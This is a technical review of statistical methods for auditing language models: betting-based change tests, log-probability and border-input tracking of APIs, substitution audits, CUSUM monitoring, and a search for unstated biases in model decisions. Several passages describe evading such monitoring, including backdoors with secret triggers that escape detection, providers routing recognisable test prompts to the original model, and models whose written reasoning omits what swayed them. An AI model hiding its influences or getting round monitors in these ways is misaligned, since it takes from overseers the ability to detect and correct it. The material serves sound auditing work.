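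The method requires φ to stay strictly between −½ and ½, so that no single prompt can wipe out the auditor's wealth. The auditor must also be able to shrink or reverse any bet, and the prompts must be independent draws. How well the network learns affects the test's power but not its false alarm rate. In practice, the most demanding requirements are a scorer for the behavior and continued access to the old model.

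### What the tolerance tolerates

Nearly every update changes a model a little, and an auditor may want to ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. To tolerate distances up to ε, the test divides the multiplier for each bet by exp(ε). If the distance is at most ε, the expected multiplier is then at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds. However, each division also reduces the wealth. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the smallest they tried, the divisions over 4,000 prompts reduce it by a factor of about 4 million.

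The fee can also delay or prevent an alarm for changes well above the tolerance, so an auditor can't assume that every larger change will be detected. Suppose the scorer only marks answers as harmful or harmless, and the harmful rate has doubled from 1 to 2 percent, which puts the distance between the models at almost 0.01. A tolerance of 0.001 raises the average number of pairs before an alarm from about 1,740 to about 4,100. With a tolerance above 0.0017, the wealth typically shrinks and the test will probably miss the change.

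### Toxicity and translation

To test the method, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. They saved ten checkpoints of each model during fine-tuning and compared each checkpoint with the original model on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They ran each test 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per run. The test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for the more distant ones.

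The false-alarm test compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The observed rate stayed below 5 percent, which means at most one false alarm in the 24 repetitions for each model. Even no false alarms in 24 repetitions would be compatible with a true rate of up to 12 percent, so Ville's inequality is better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than this experiment.

To test the tolerance, they fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3, each on a different set of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics and translation. All five became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a version trained to refuse less. With the tolerance set at 0.0038, which is about the effect of changing Llama 3's sampling settings, the test flagged all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance.

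For one version, 3 of 24 runs raised an alarm at tolerances that should have prevented it. The paper puts the probability at 8.6 percent, but that is the chance of exactly three false alarms. The chance of three or more is 11.6 percent, so bad luck is a plausible explanation. However, the researchers estimated distances from the wealth's growth rate, which gives smaller numbers than their definition does. Some changes that seemed within the tolerance may therefore have been outside it, where the 5 percent limit on false alarms doesn't apply.

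In the translation experiment, the tolerance was 0.0072, the effect of adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The test then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. This was a very large change, since Aya averaged 0.30 on a standard translation measure and Llama 3 averaged 0.17.

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Ordinary prompts would almost never contain the trigger, so the measured effect would be close to zero.

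### One letter every hour

Testers who only want to know whether a model has changed don't need to score its answers, and they can use a meaningless prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests, partly because the server processes requests from different users together. The test therefore averages them over an earlier and a later group of requests and measures the difference between the averages.

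The researchers tried this on five open models that they had altered slightly, for instance with a few steps of fine-tuning. They report the AUC, the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 with ten requests per side, and a test of 100 algebra questions, each asked ten times per side, reached 0.878. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

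Testers need fewer observations when an API reports log probabilities, because they don't have to estimate the probabilities from sampled answers. Suppose an update raises the probability of a token from 50 to 51 percent. Testers who see only which token the model picked need about 39,200 observations each before and after the update. If the API reports the token's log probability, that value rises by 0.02. If server noise in the value has a standard deviation of 0.02, 16 requests each before and after the update are enough.

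Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) every hour for more than four months. Each hour they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if the difference was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights.

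The strict threshold was necessary because the endpoints were monitored for a combined total of almost 43 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. An ordinary alpha of 0.05 would have flagged nearly 19,000 of them even if nothing had changed. But nobody knows the 12-deviation rule's false alarm rate in practice. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not answer. The method is also poor at finding gradual changes because it compares adjacent days, and a drift spread over weeks barely changes the results from one day to the next.

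### Prompts on the edge between two answers

Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, return log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) searches for "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely. At temperature zero a model should always pick its most likely token, but when two are tied, rounding and server noise determine which one it picks, so the output varies.

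Such ties are extremely sensitive to changes in the model. If Δ is the gap between the model's raw scores for two tokens and T is the temperature, the model picks the leading token rather than the other with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

Suppose a small update turns a tie between two tokens into a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, which takes about 628,000 samples per group to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73 percent, and 66 samples per group are enough. At 0.001, the model picks the leading token almost every time. If one token was already far ahead before the update, lowering the temperature makes the change harder to detect, because the model gives the same answer before and after.

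To find border inputs, the testers send very short prompts three times each and keep those that get different answers. They record 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs. Each later check takes 15 requests, three per prompt. If two answers to each prompt were still exactly equally likely, the chance that each of the five prompts would get three identical answers is about 1 in 1,000. In experiments on nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best method that uses only the answers reached 0.61 at that price.

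The researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes: the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The researchers counted a change as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days, a rule that would delay any alarm by four days.

### Cheaper substitutes

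A provider can save money by serving a compressed version of a model, with its numbers stored less precisely, for some or all requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this using ordinary prompts, which a dishonest provider can't easily recognize as a test. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the API once each and runs each prompt 100 times on an authentic copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor ranks the API's answer among the copy's answers by how predictable its words are to the copy. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to have any rank. Too many high or low ranks indicate a substitute.

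Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all possible shares of substituted requests. The average was between 39 and 64 percent for models compressed to 4-bit numbers and close to 90 percent for most hidden instructions that disable safeguards. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it was 4.9 percent, the same as the false alarm rate, so 100 prompts gave no information about whether these versions had been substituted. A customer whose test found no change could not conclude that the provider was serving the full model.

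*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audits resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models. Each question asks the model to choose at random from a short list of options, such as numbers or colors. Models pick some options more often than others, in a stable and distinctive pattern. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. It costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

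In a trial with 16 models, the audit was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time for each of the four models examined in detail. For each, 15 of the 16 cases were substitutions, so a test that always raised an alarm would have been correct 94 percent of the time. The result is therefore good evidence of high power but weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. With 50 requests instead of 250, accuracy for GLM-5.3 fell to 91.5 percent.

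| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on behavior scores | Old model and a scorer | Up to 2,000 | Almost 80% detection of the closest checkpoints |
| Log probabilities | An API that reports them | 10 before, 10 after | AUC 0.915 |
| Border inputs | 250 stored answers | 15 | AUC 0.9 |
| Rank test | An authentic copy | 100 | 39–64% average power for 4-bit versions |
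| Relay audit | 5,000 stored answers | 250 | Over 99.5% correct for four models |

The results are not directly comparable, because replacing a whole model is a much larger change than a few steps of fine-tuning.

### An alarm does not show harm

All these tests can flag a model that has improved or has not changed in any important way. Aya, for example, translated better than Llama 3. One of the 37 changes found with log probabilities altered the tokens the API displayed but not their probabilities. Zhu and colleagues found that a rival test, which compares answers character by character, flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face every time because the API omitted a space at the start of each answer.

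Miao and colleagues examined this problem by changing the settings and instructions while keeping the model the same. The audit flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99 percent of the time under instructions such as a request to answer in the JSON data format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 percent of audits after minor changes, but failed every audit after most of the large changes. A customer who accused a reseller of fraud after such an alarm could easily be wrong.

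A test that finds no change may have missed one. When the Claude routing fault began, it affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, so a check with 15 requests would have had an 11 percent chance of including an affected one. A provider could also recognize a test prompt like "x" and send it to the original model.

The cheap tests are still useful because they can show when the model changed, so testers know which answers to count as "before" and which as "after". But even with that date, showing that bad answers rose from 1.0 to 1.2 percent takes about 42,700 scored answers from each period.

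### Restarting the bet

Richter and colleagues' test compares two fixed models, so any difference is present from the first prompt. In continuous monitoring, the change may come after months of unchanged behavior, and a single bettor must win back the wealth it lost in those months before the test can detect the change.

If the bet is sized for a rise from 1 to 2 percent, the bettor's wealth typically shrinks before the change about four-fifths as fast as it grows afterward. After 50,000 answers at the old rate, the bettor needs about 40,000 at the new rate just to get back to one unit. The test therefore takes longer to detect a change when the model has behaved well for longer beforehand.

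In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a remedy meant for factories, the cumulative sum chart or CUSUM. In betting terms, whenever the wealth falls below one unit, the bettor starts again with one:

new wealth = multiplier × max(old wealth, 1)

If the wealth starts at 1, a harmful answer doubles it to 2, and about 68 harmless answers bring it back to 1. When 1 percent of answers are harmful, they come about 100 answers apart, so the wealth usually returns to 1 before the next one. At 2 percent they come about 50 apart, so the wealth tends to double again before it has fallen back to 1, and it grows over time.

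Because the bettor never runs out of money, a false alarm will eventually happen. The 5 percent limit therefore no longer makes sense, and statisticians instead use the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length. They also measure the detection delay, which is the number of answers between the change and the alarm. Raising the alarm level lengthens both. The table gives approximate averages for this bet, with the delay counted from a wealth of one unit.

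| Alarm level | Answers until a false alarm | Delay after a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10,000 | 670 |
| 250 | 100,000 | 1,200 |
| 2,500 | 1 million | 1,800 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 590 answers to the detection delay. A team that scores 1,000 answers a day could have a false alarm every ten days and a delay of 16 hours, or a false alarm every three years and a delay of less than two days. Most teams should prefer the second option, since people soon stop investigating an alarm that is wrong every ten days.

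### E-detectors

The alarm levels in the table depend on knowing that the answers are independent and that the old rate is exactly 1 percent. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a guarantee that holds much more generally. Their bettor starts a new bet with one fresh unit before every answer and adds up the wealth of all the bets:

new total = multiplier × (old total + 1)

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, another classical method. If nothing has changed, no bet is expected to make money. The bettor puts in one unit per answer, so the expected total after n answers is at most n. If the bettor stops at a time that depends on the data, the expected total is at most the expected number of answers. The total is at least 1/α when an alarm comes, so the average number of answers before a false alarm is at least 1/α. Shin and colleagues call any process whose expected value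 is bounded in this way an e-detector. CUSUM is one too, because its wealth equals the value of the largest of these bets, which can't exceed their sum.

With an e-detector, an alarm level of 20 guarantees only that a false alarm takes at least 20 answers to occur, on average. To guarantee an average of at least 100,000 answers, a team has to set the level at 100,000. For CUSUM in the worked example, this raises the detection delay from about 1,200 answers to 2,700. The longer delay is needed for the guarantee to hold without assuming that the answers are independent.

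Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using the point difference in each game. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points, and set the level at 1,000 games, or about 12 regular seasons. The detector found an improvement in early 2015, months after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

Alarm levels calculated from a statistical model of the data can fail badly when that model is wrong. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer to detect when a language model starts making things up. A version that assumed normally distributed measurements took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, far above the theoretical minimum. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The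 rule detected a deliberate decline in only 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without a decline.

### Monitoring without the old model

A company can't always keep an old model running for comparison. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the old model with a fixed calibration set of examples from before the change. For each new item, the bettor chooses a function f that should be high if something has changed. The return on the bet is f for the new item minus the average of f over the calibration set. The bettor can revise f as data arrive, and in one version a language model proposes concepts to look for. Adding up restarted bets gives an approximate e-detector.

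The false-alarm guarantee holds exactly only as the calibration set becomes infinitely large, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments. That is encouraging for a hospital that has just installed an AI note-taker, one of the cases Zhou and colleagues studied. However, 30 examples still leave an error of about 0.18 standard deviations in the average of any fixed f, which affects every later bet. A small calibration set therefore seems better suited to detecting large shifts than small ones.

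Monitoring a single stream also makes it harder to tell what changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in users, prompts, retrieved documents, tools and the model itself as possible sources of drift. Richter and colleagues send the same prompts to both models, which removes differences in what users ask.

### Alarms from a mortgage model

Banks have a similar problem with statistical models that predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, even if the model still predicts equally well who will. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates changes in the number of early repayments from changes in how well the model predicts them. It takes the number each month as given, examines only which loans were repaid early, and estimates a slope that measures how strongly repayments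 follow the model's scores.

Xu starts a new confidence sequence for the slope every month. If the slope is constant, the intervals should share at least one value, so the rule raises an alarm when they share none. With an alpha of 0.05, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

On American mortgage data starting in January 2016, the rule raised an alarm in April 2018 for a model frozen in 2015, and in August 2019 for one retrained every January. These were the 28th and 44th months, so the 20-month guarantee alone could not rule out false alarms. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because when Xu simulated outcomes with a constant slope, only about 1.5 to 4 percent of runs raised any alarm in 116 months.

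Neither alarm meant that a model had become unacceptable. A separate e-process tested whether the slope had fallen below a preset limit, and it stayed under its alarm level for both models. The retrained model's August 2019 alarm suggested a stronger relationship between scores and repayments, although Xu's slope estimates averaged slightly lower afterward (0.927 versus 0.954). The restarted intervals can show that the slope changed without reliably showing how.

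Xu also simulated a harmful fall in the slope, with 4,000 loans a month. The median time to detect it was 45 months for a restarted sum of bets on the slope and 16 months for a CUSUM based on the scores. But in simulations with a large shift in how many people repaid early and no change in the slope, the CUSUM raised an alarm 81 percent of the time and the slope test never did. A bank that relied on the CUSUM would find real faults more than two years sooner, though it would often review a model that needed only a new estimate of the overall repayment rate.

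## Searching for small biases across many possible causes

An auditor who compares two versions of a model looks for one difference, but a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications may have to look for hundreds of possible biases, because anything from an applicant's name to the tone of the writing could sway the decision. The model's written reasoning may not mention the factor that swayed it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for these unmentioned influences. They reported 52 in seven models, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points.

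### From 30 applications to 52 biases

The search covered decisions on whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 resumes), approve a loan (2,500 applications) or admit a student (1,500 applications). For each task, the researchers sorted the applications into ten groups of similar ones and showed three from each group to OpenAI's o3, which proposed attributes that might influence a biased reader. o3 did not see any of the tested models' decisions, so it could not pick attributes because they happened to look influential in the data.

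Another model then wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. For gender, it might change "Christopher" and "he" to "Christina" and "she" but leave the grades unchanged. A third model checked whether the two versions differed in other ways, and this check removed 235 of 556 candidate attributes. Resume length failed, for example, because the longer resumes also listed more accomplishments.

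Each tested model made a decision on both versions in each pair, starting with 200 pairs per attribute and using roughly twice as many at each later stage. The search dropped an attribute if the model cited it as a reason in over 30 percent of the answers checked, because its influence was then not hidden. The search also stopped early when the evidence was very strong or when a significant result had become very unlikely.

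Each detected bias was measured on 766 to 2,500 pairs, and the biases ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 6.0 points higher when the application gave a minority ethnicity. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate was 4.4 points higher when the writing was formal, and QwQ-32B's interview rate was 4.0 points higher when resumes mentioned Spanish, which the job did not require. The other models were Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Excluding Grok, all 22 gender biases favored women, and all 21 biases involving race, ethnicity or religion favored minorities.

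The 52 results represent fewer than 52 separate biases, because six of the attributes in the hiring task are different ways of signaling gender, and the same attribute can count once for each model. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

### Only the flips count

As with paired programming tasks, McNemar's test uses only the flips, which here are the pairs in which the decision changes. If b pairs flip in favor of the attribute and c flip against it, the test statistic is

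z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked this formula in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal significance level of 5 percent, its false alarm rate never exceeded 5.4 percent.

The sample-size formula for paired tasks applies here too. It comes from scoring each pair +1 for a flip in favor, −1 for a flip against and 0 for no flip. The average score is the effect, δ. The squared score is 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of pairs that flip, r. The variance of one score is the average square minus the squared average, or r − δ², and the standard error over n pairs is √((r − δ²)/n). Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors, for 80 percent power at an alpha of 0.05, gives

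n = 7.85 × (r − δ²)/δ²

Detecting a 2-point effect takes about 970 pairs if 5 percent of pairs flip and 3,920 if 20 percent do. With 5 percent flipping, 1,000 pairs would contain about 35 flips one way and 15 the other, which is very lopsided. With 20 percent flipping, the split would be about 110 to 90, which could easily be chance.

Some flips are purely random. Arcuschin and colleagues asked for one answer per version at a temperature of 0.7, so a model could approve a borderline application once and reject an identical copy the next time. These flips raise r without adding to δ, which makes the bias harder to detect.

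The paper's table of minimum detectable effects assumes that 20 percent of pairs flip. For 1,600 pairs, it lists 3.1 points at an alpha of 0.05 and 4.6 points at 0.001, which match the results of the formula. The paper concludes that the search could typically detect effects of 4 to 5 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average detected effect of 3.4 points.

Flips were probably rarer than the table assumes. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) shows how to recover the number of flips from a published difference, p-value and sample size. The difference times n gives b − c, and dividing that by the z-score for the p-value and squaring the result gives b + c, the number of flips. For the five main examples in the bias paper, this gives flip rates between 8 and 16 percent, mostly around 10. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the minimum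 detectable effect for 1,600 pairs at an alpha of 0.001 is 3.3 points.

### Two hundred chances of a false alarm

At an alpha of 0.05, testers who try 200 attributes that have no effect should expect about 10 false alarms. If 20 of the 200 attributes have an effect and each test has 80 percent power, they should expect 16 correct detections and 9 false ones, so more than a third of their findings would be wrong.

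The Bonferroni correction tests each attribute at 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false alarm among the 200 tests is at most 5 percent, even if the tests are related. The cutoff rises from 1.96 to 3.66 standard errors. A sample that gave 80 percent power for a single test now gives only about 20 percent, and restoring 80 percent power takes 2.6 times as many pairs.

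Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict goal in 1995. Their procedure (BH) controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Testers sort the K p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05/K, and report the first k. Each finding raises the cutoff for the others. With 17 findings among 200 attributes, the cutoff is 0.00425, which is 17 times Bonferroni's.

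The table gives the number of pairs per attribute needed to detect a 2-point effect with 80 percent power. The BH row assumes that 20 of the 200 attributes have a real effect.

| Method | 5% of pairs flip | 20% of pairs flip |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute, alpha 0.05 | 970 | 3,920 |
| BH, 200 attributes | 1,700 | 6,850 |
| Bonferroni, 200 attributes | 2,520 | 10,120 |

If only one attribute had an effect, BH would need about as many pairs as Bonferroni. Increasing the number of candidate attributes from 200 to 2,000 raises the number of pairs Bonferroni needs for each attribute by only about a quarter.

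Arcuschin and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction separately in each of 21 runs, one for every combination of model and task. If no attribute had any effect, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each run would produce about one false alarm across all 21. They reported 52 detections, so nearly all of them should reflect real differences in how the models treated the two versions.

The correction can also give false reassurance. In a follow-up with the older model Gemma 2 9B, they tested 281 attributes, which lowered the cutoff to 0.00018. Approval rates were 2.2 points higher for women (p = 0.003) and 1.8 points higher for African Americans (p = 0.002). The 95 percent intervals implied by these p-values, 0.7 to 3.7 points for women and 0.7 to 2.9 for African Americans, both exclude zero. The paper nonetheless reports "zero significant biases" for demographic attributes and suggests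 that the biases an earlier study had found in other tasks do not appear in loan decisions. That study had already given a reason to test gender and race, so it would have been better to test them as a separate, small group. The paper does call one attribute significant, the ratio of loan to income, but its p-value of 0.001 is also above the cutoff.

### Combining e-values across attributes

Tests of different attributes are related because they use the same applications, and some attributes may be versions of one another. BH's guarantee for p-values requires the tests to be independent or to have a form of positive dependence. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced e-BH, a procedure without this requirement. Testers sort the K e-values from largest to smallest, find the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least K/(k × α), and report the first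 k attributes. With 200 attributes and an alpha of 0.05, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 4,000, while ten findings need at least 400 each.

If the procedure reports R findings, each has an e-value of at least K/(R × α). Each false finding adds 1/R to the share of false findings, which is therefore at most its e-value times α/K. Each attribute without an effect has an expected e-value of at most 1, and there are at most K such attributes, so the expected share of false findings is at most α. This proof needs no assumption about dependence, because expected values add up whether or not the quantities are related.

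Testers can get an e-value from paired decisions by betting on the direction of each flip. Suppose they bet half their money that at least 60 percent of flips will favor the attribute and half that at least 60 percent will go against it. Each flip multiplies the half bet on its direction by 1.2 and the other half by 0.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash's admission rate was 4.3 percentage points higher when students were female, and the recovered counts of about 132 flips in favor of women and 76 against give an e-value of about 610.

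The p-value for the same result is 0.00012, low enough to pass Bonferroni with 200 attributes. The e-value would pass e-BH only if at least six other attributes had e-values of about 570 or more. This loss of power is common. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often produces far fewer false discoveries than it is allowed to, and proposes a way to recover some power. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) offers another improvement that keeps the guarantee. For a search with a fixed number of applications, Bonferroni or BH will usually find more. E-BH is more attractive when testers keep adding applications and want to check the results as they go.

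### What early stopping guarantees

The bias search uses O'Brien–Fleming-type cutoffs, which are very strict early on, to limit false alarms from repeated looks at the data. With 80 attributes, the cutoff falls from about 6.2 standard errors after 30 percent of the data to 3.42 at the end. The last cutoff should be slightly higher to account for the earlier looks. By the normal approximation, leaving out this adjustment raises the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 5.5 percent per run, and it could never more than double the rate. The increase is too small to cast doubt on the 52 results.

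The search also drops an attribute if, on current results, it has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching significance. This cannot add false alarms, because the Bonferroni correction still counts the dropped attributes, but it can make the search miss real biases. In the hiring task, with 10 percent of pairs flipping and 80 attributes, the rule would drop an attribute if the observed difference after 400 pairs were below about 1.3 points. An attribute with a real 3-point bias would be dropped about 14 percent of the time. Most of those cases would have missed the final cutoff anyway, so power falls only from about 52 to 50 percent. Together, the two stopping rules cut the total cost from about $7,500 to $5,000.

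Readers can easily mistake an attribute the search stopped testing for one that makes no difference. In one run, listing pronouns on a resume lowered the interview rate by 1.6 percentage points (p = 0.059), and the search stopped testing that attribute. The implied 95 percent interval runs from a 3.3-point penalty to a 0.1-point advantage, so the penalty could still be as large as the average reported bias. The paper's tables also mark attributes "n.s." (not significant) whether they failed the test or were never proposed for that model's run.

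Two checks give an idea of how much the search misses. When Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply a secret bias, the search caught 34 of 40 cases. But the model was told to always approve the favored group or always reject the disfavored one, so this result is weak evidence about 3-point effects. Five repeats of the loan search with Gemma 3 12B are more informative. They found a gender bias every time but a bias toward ethnic minorities only twice, as one would expect if the second bias is real and the search has about an even chance of detecting it.

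### Why 17 of the 52 intervals include zero

The paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each bias, and 17 of the 52 intervals include zero, even though all 52 biases passed a much stricter test than 0.05. This happens because only the test uses the pairing. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* lists among methods for two separate groups. The method treats the approvals of the two versions as if they came from different applicants.

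Intervals that use the recovered flips are much narrower:

| Result | Difference in points | Published interval | Paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, minority ethnicity, loans | 6.0 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 4.4 to 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, female gender, admissions | 4.3 | 1.0 to 7.6 | 2.1 to 6.5 |
| QwQ-32B, Spanish, hiring | 4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 | 2.4 to 5.6 |

Ignoring the pairing widens intervals less when the two members of each pair are less alike. In simulations of matched patients, *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* found that ignoring the pairing typically made intervals 5 to 17 percent wider. Here it makes them 50 to 140 percent wider, because the two versions of an application are nearly identical.

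The paper doesn't give p-values for the 17 results, but they aren't needed, because any result that passes McNemar's test at 0.05 or below has a paired 95 percent interval that excludes zero. The 17 intervals are therefore no reason to doubt those biases, and the paper understates its evidence when it reports that 67 percent of the intervals confirm significance.

### Selected effects and fresh samples

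The sizes of the effects are less certain than their existence, because estimates selected for significance tend to be too large. Arcuschin and colleagues say that the effects should be read as lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline detections. That reasoning supports a lower bound on the number of biases, but not on their sizes.

Suppose the true bias is 2 points, 10 percent of pairs flip, and the search uses 1,490 pairs and corrects for 80 attributes. An observed difference must then be at least 2.8 points to be significant. The search would detect the bias about 16 percent of the time, and the estimates in those cases would average 3.2 points. Claude's 6.0-point preference in loan decisions is 7.3 standard errors from zero, so selecting for significance has probably inflated it very little. The many reported biases of 2 or 3 points are more likely to be exaggerated.

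One experiment in the paper comes close to a replication. It tested nine hiring attributes on Gemma 3 12B, using newly written versions of the resumes. The four attributes that had been significant in the main search had an average effect of 1.6 points, while the other five, which had not been significant, averaged 2.0. The four had originally shown effects of 2.8 to 5.1 points, but in other models, so the drop could reflect differences between models as well as selection. The results suggest that a significant effect in one model is a poor guide to which attributes matter most in another.

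A confirmation sample would separate the two explanations. Testers would predict the direction of each detected attribute's effect, then test each attribute once on the same model, with applications that the search had not used. Because the testers chose the attributes without using the new data, the new estimates are not inflated, provided the testers report all of them and don't average them with the old ones. If 10 percent of pairs flip, a one-sided test at 0.05 needs about 530 pairs to detect a 3.4-point effect with 80 percent power. The original estimates may be too high, so planning for a 2-point effect is safer. That takes about 1,540 pairs.

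Confirming all 52 results this way would have taken about 80,000 pairs. The original search used more than 1.1 million, so this would have added about 7 percent to the number of decisions. That seems well worth the money, especially if a company intends to retrain a model because of the results.

Testers can still use both samples as evidence by multiplying their e-values. If fresh applications gave an e-value of 7 for Gemini's preference for female students, the combined value would be about 4,300, enough to pass e-BH among 200 attributes even if it were the only bias detected. The product measures the evidence that a bias exists, but testers should still estimate the bias's size from the fresh sample.

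Testing on new applications does not fix a flaw in how the versions were written. If adding Spanish to a resume also makes the applicant seem Hispanic, more pairs will confirm the effect without showing whether the model responds to the language skill or the perceived ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin to separate the two. Spanish had the largest effect in three of four models, which they take as a sign that ethnicity or culture plays a part. But they used only 200 pairs per language and model, so the minimum detectable effect is about 6 percentage points if 10 percent of pairs flip. They also did not include QwQ-32B, the model in which the search had found the bias.

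## Evaluations that stop early or choose their next question

The bias search could collect more than a million decisions because each one took only a short answer. Other observations cost far more. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. According to the UK AI Security Institute's page *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens. When experts have to grade the answers, their time may cost more than running the model. Evaluators therefore want to stop as soon as they have enough data, or to spend their budget on the most informative questions.

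### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Stopping an evaluation as soon as a difference is significant adds false alarms and exaggerates the difference. A team that stops when its interval is narrow enough avoids most of both problems. Near a rate of 50 percent, the width of an interval depends almost entirely on the number of observations, so the team stops at about the same point whatever the results.

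Stopping early can save observations because the evaluator doesn't have to know the rate in advance. A 97 percent interval that is 5 percentage points wide takes about 1,880 independent observations at a rate of 50 percent but only 360 at 5 percent. At 1 percent the formula gives 75, a sample that would contain less than one success on average, so a narrow interval near zero can be very misleading.

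AISI's tool optstop, which Pilditch's paper presents, stops evaluations in this way. It assumes that the success rates of the questions in a group, written as log odds, follow a bell curve:

log odds of question i = μ + σzᵢ

Here μ is the group's center, σ measures how much the questions differ, and zᵢ is question i's position on the bell curve. The program estimates them together, starting from a broad prior centered on a success rate of 50 percent. If a model has solved a question twice in two tries, the estimate for that question falls between 100 percent and the average for the other questions. With more tries, the estimate moves toward the model's observed success rate on that question.

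At regular intervals, optstop recalculates the range that contains the group's average success rate with 97 percent probability, according to this model. It stops testing the group when the range is less than 5 percentage points wide, or when more data barely narrow it. It also stops repeating individual questions whose success rates it has already estimated precisely enough.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. Optstop would have skipped between 57 and 97 percent of the attempts, and the shortened results differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the shortened run is the beginning of the full one. The savings also depend on how large the original plan was. Stopping after 800 attempts saves 60 percent of a plan for 2,000 but only 20 percent of a plan for 1,000. For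 right-or-wrong and continuous scores, plain averages of the same number of attempts, taken in random order, were also within 1.7 points of the full result, so evaluators who could have guessed the right sample size would have lost little by fixing it in advance.

In a simulation with moderately varied questions, optstop's nominal 94 percent intervals contained the true rate only about 80 percent of the time. One possible reason is that optstop averages the success rates of the questions in the test, which leaves out some of the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions.

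### A safeguard for rare successes

A model that can carry out a dangerous task once in 150 tries is very different from one that can't do it at all. So when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the width of its interval by five before checking whether to stop.

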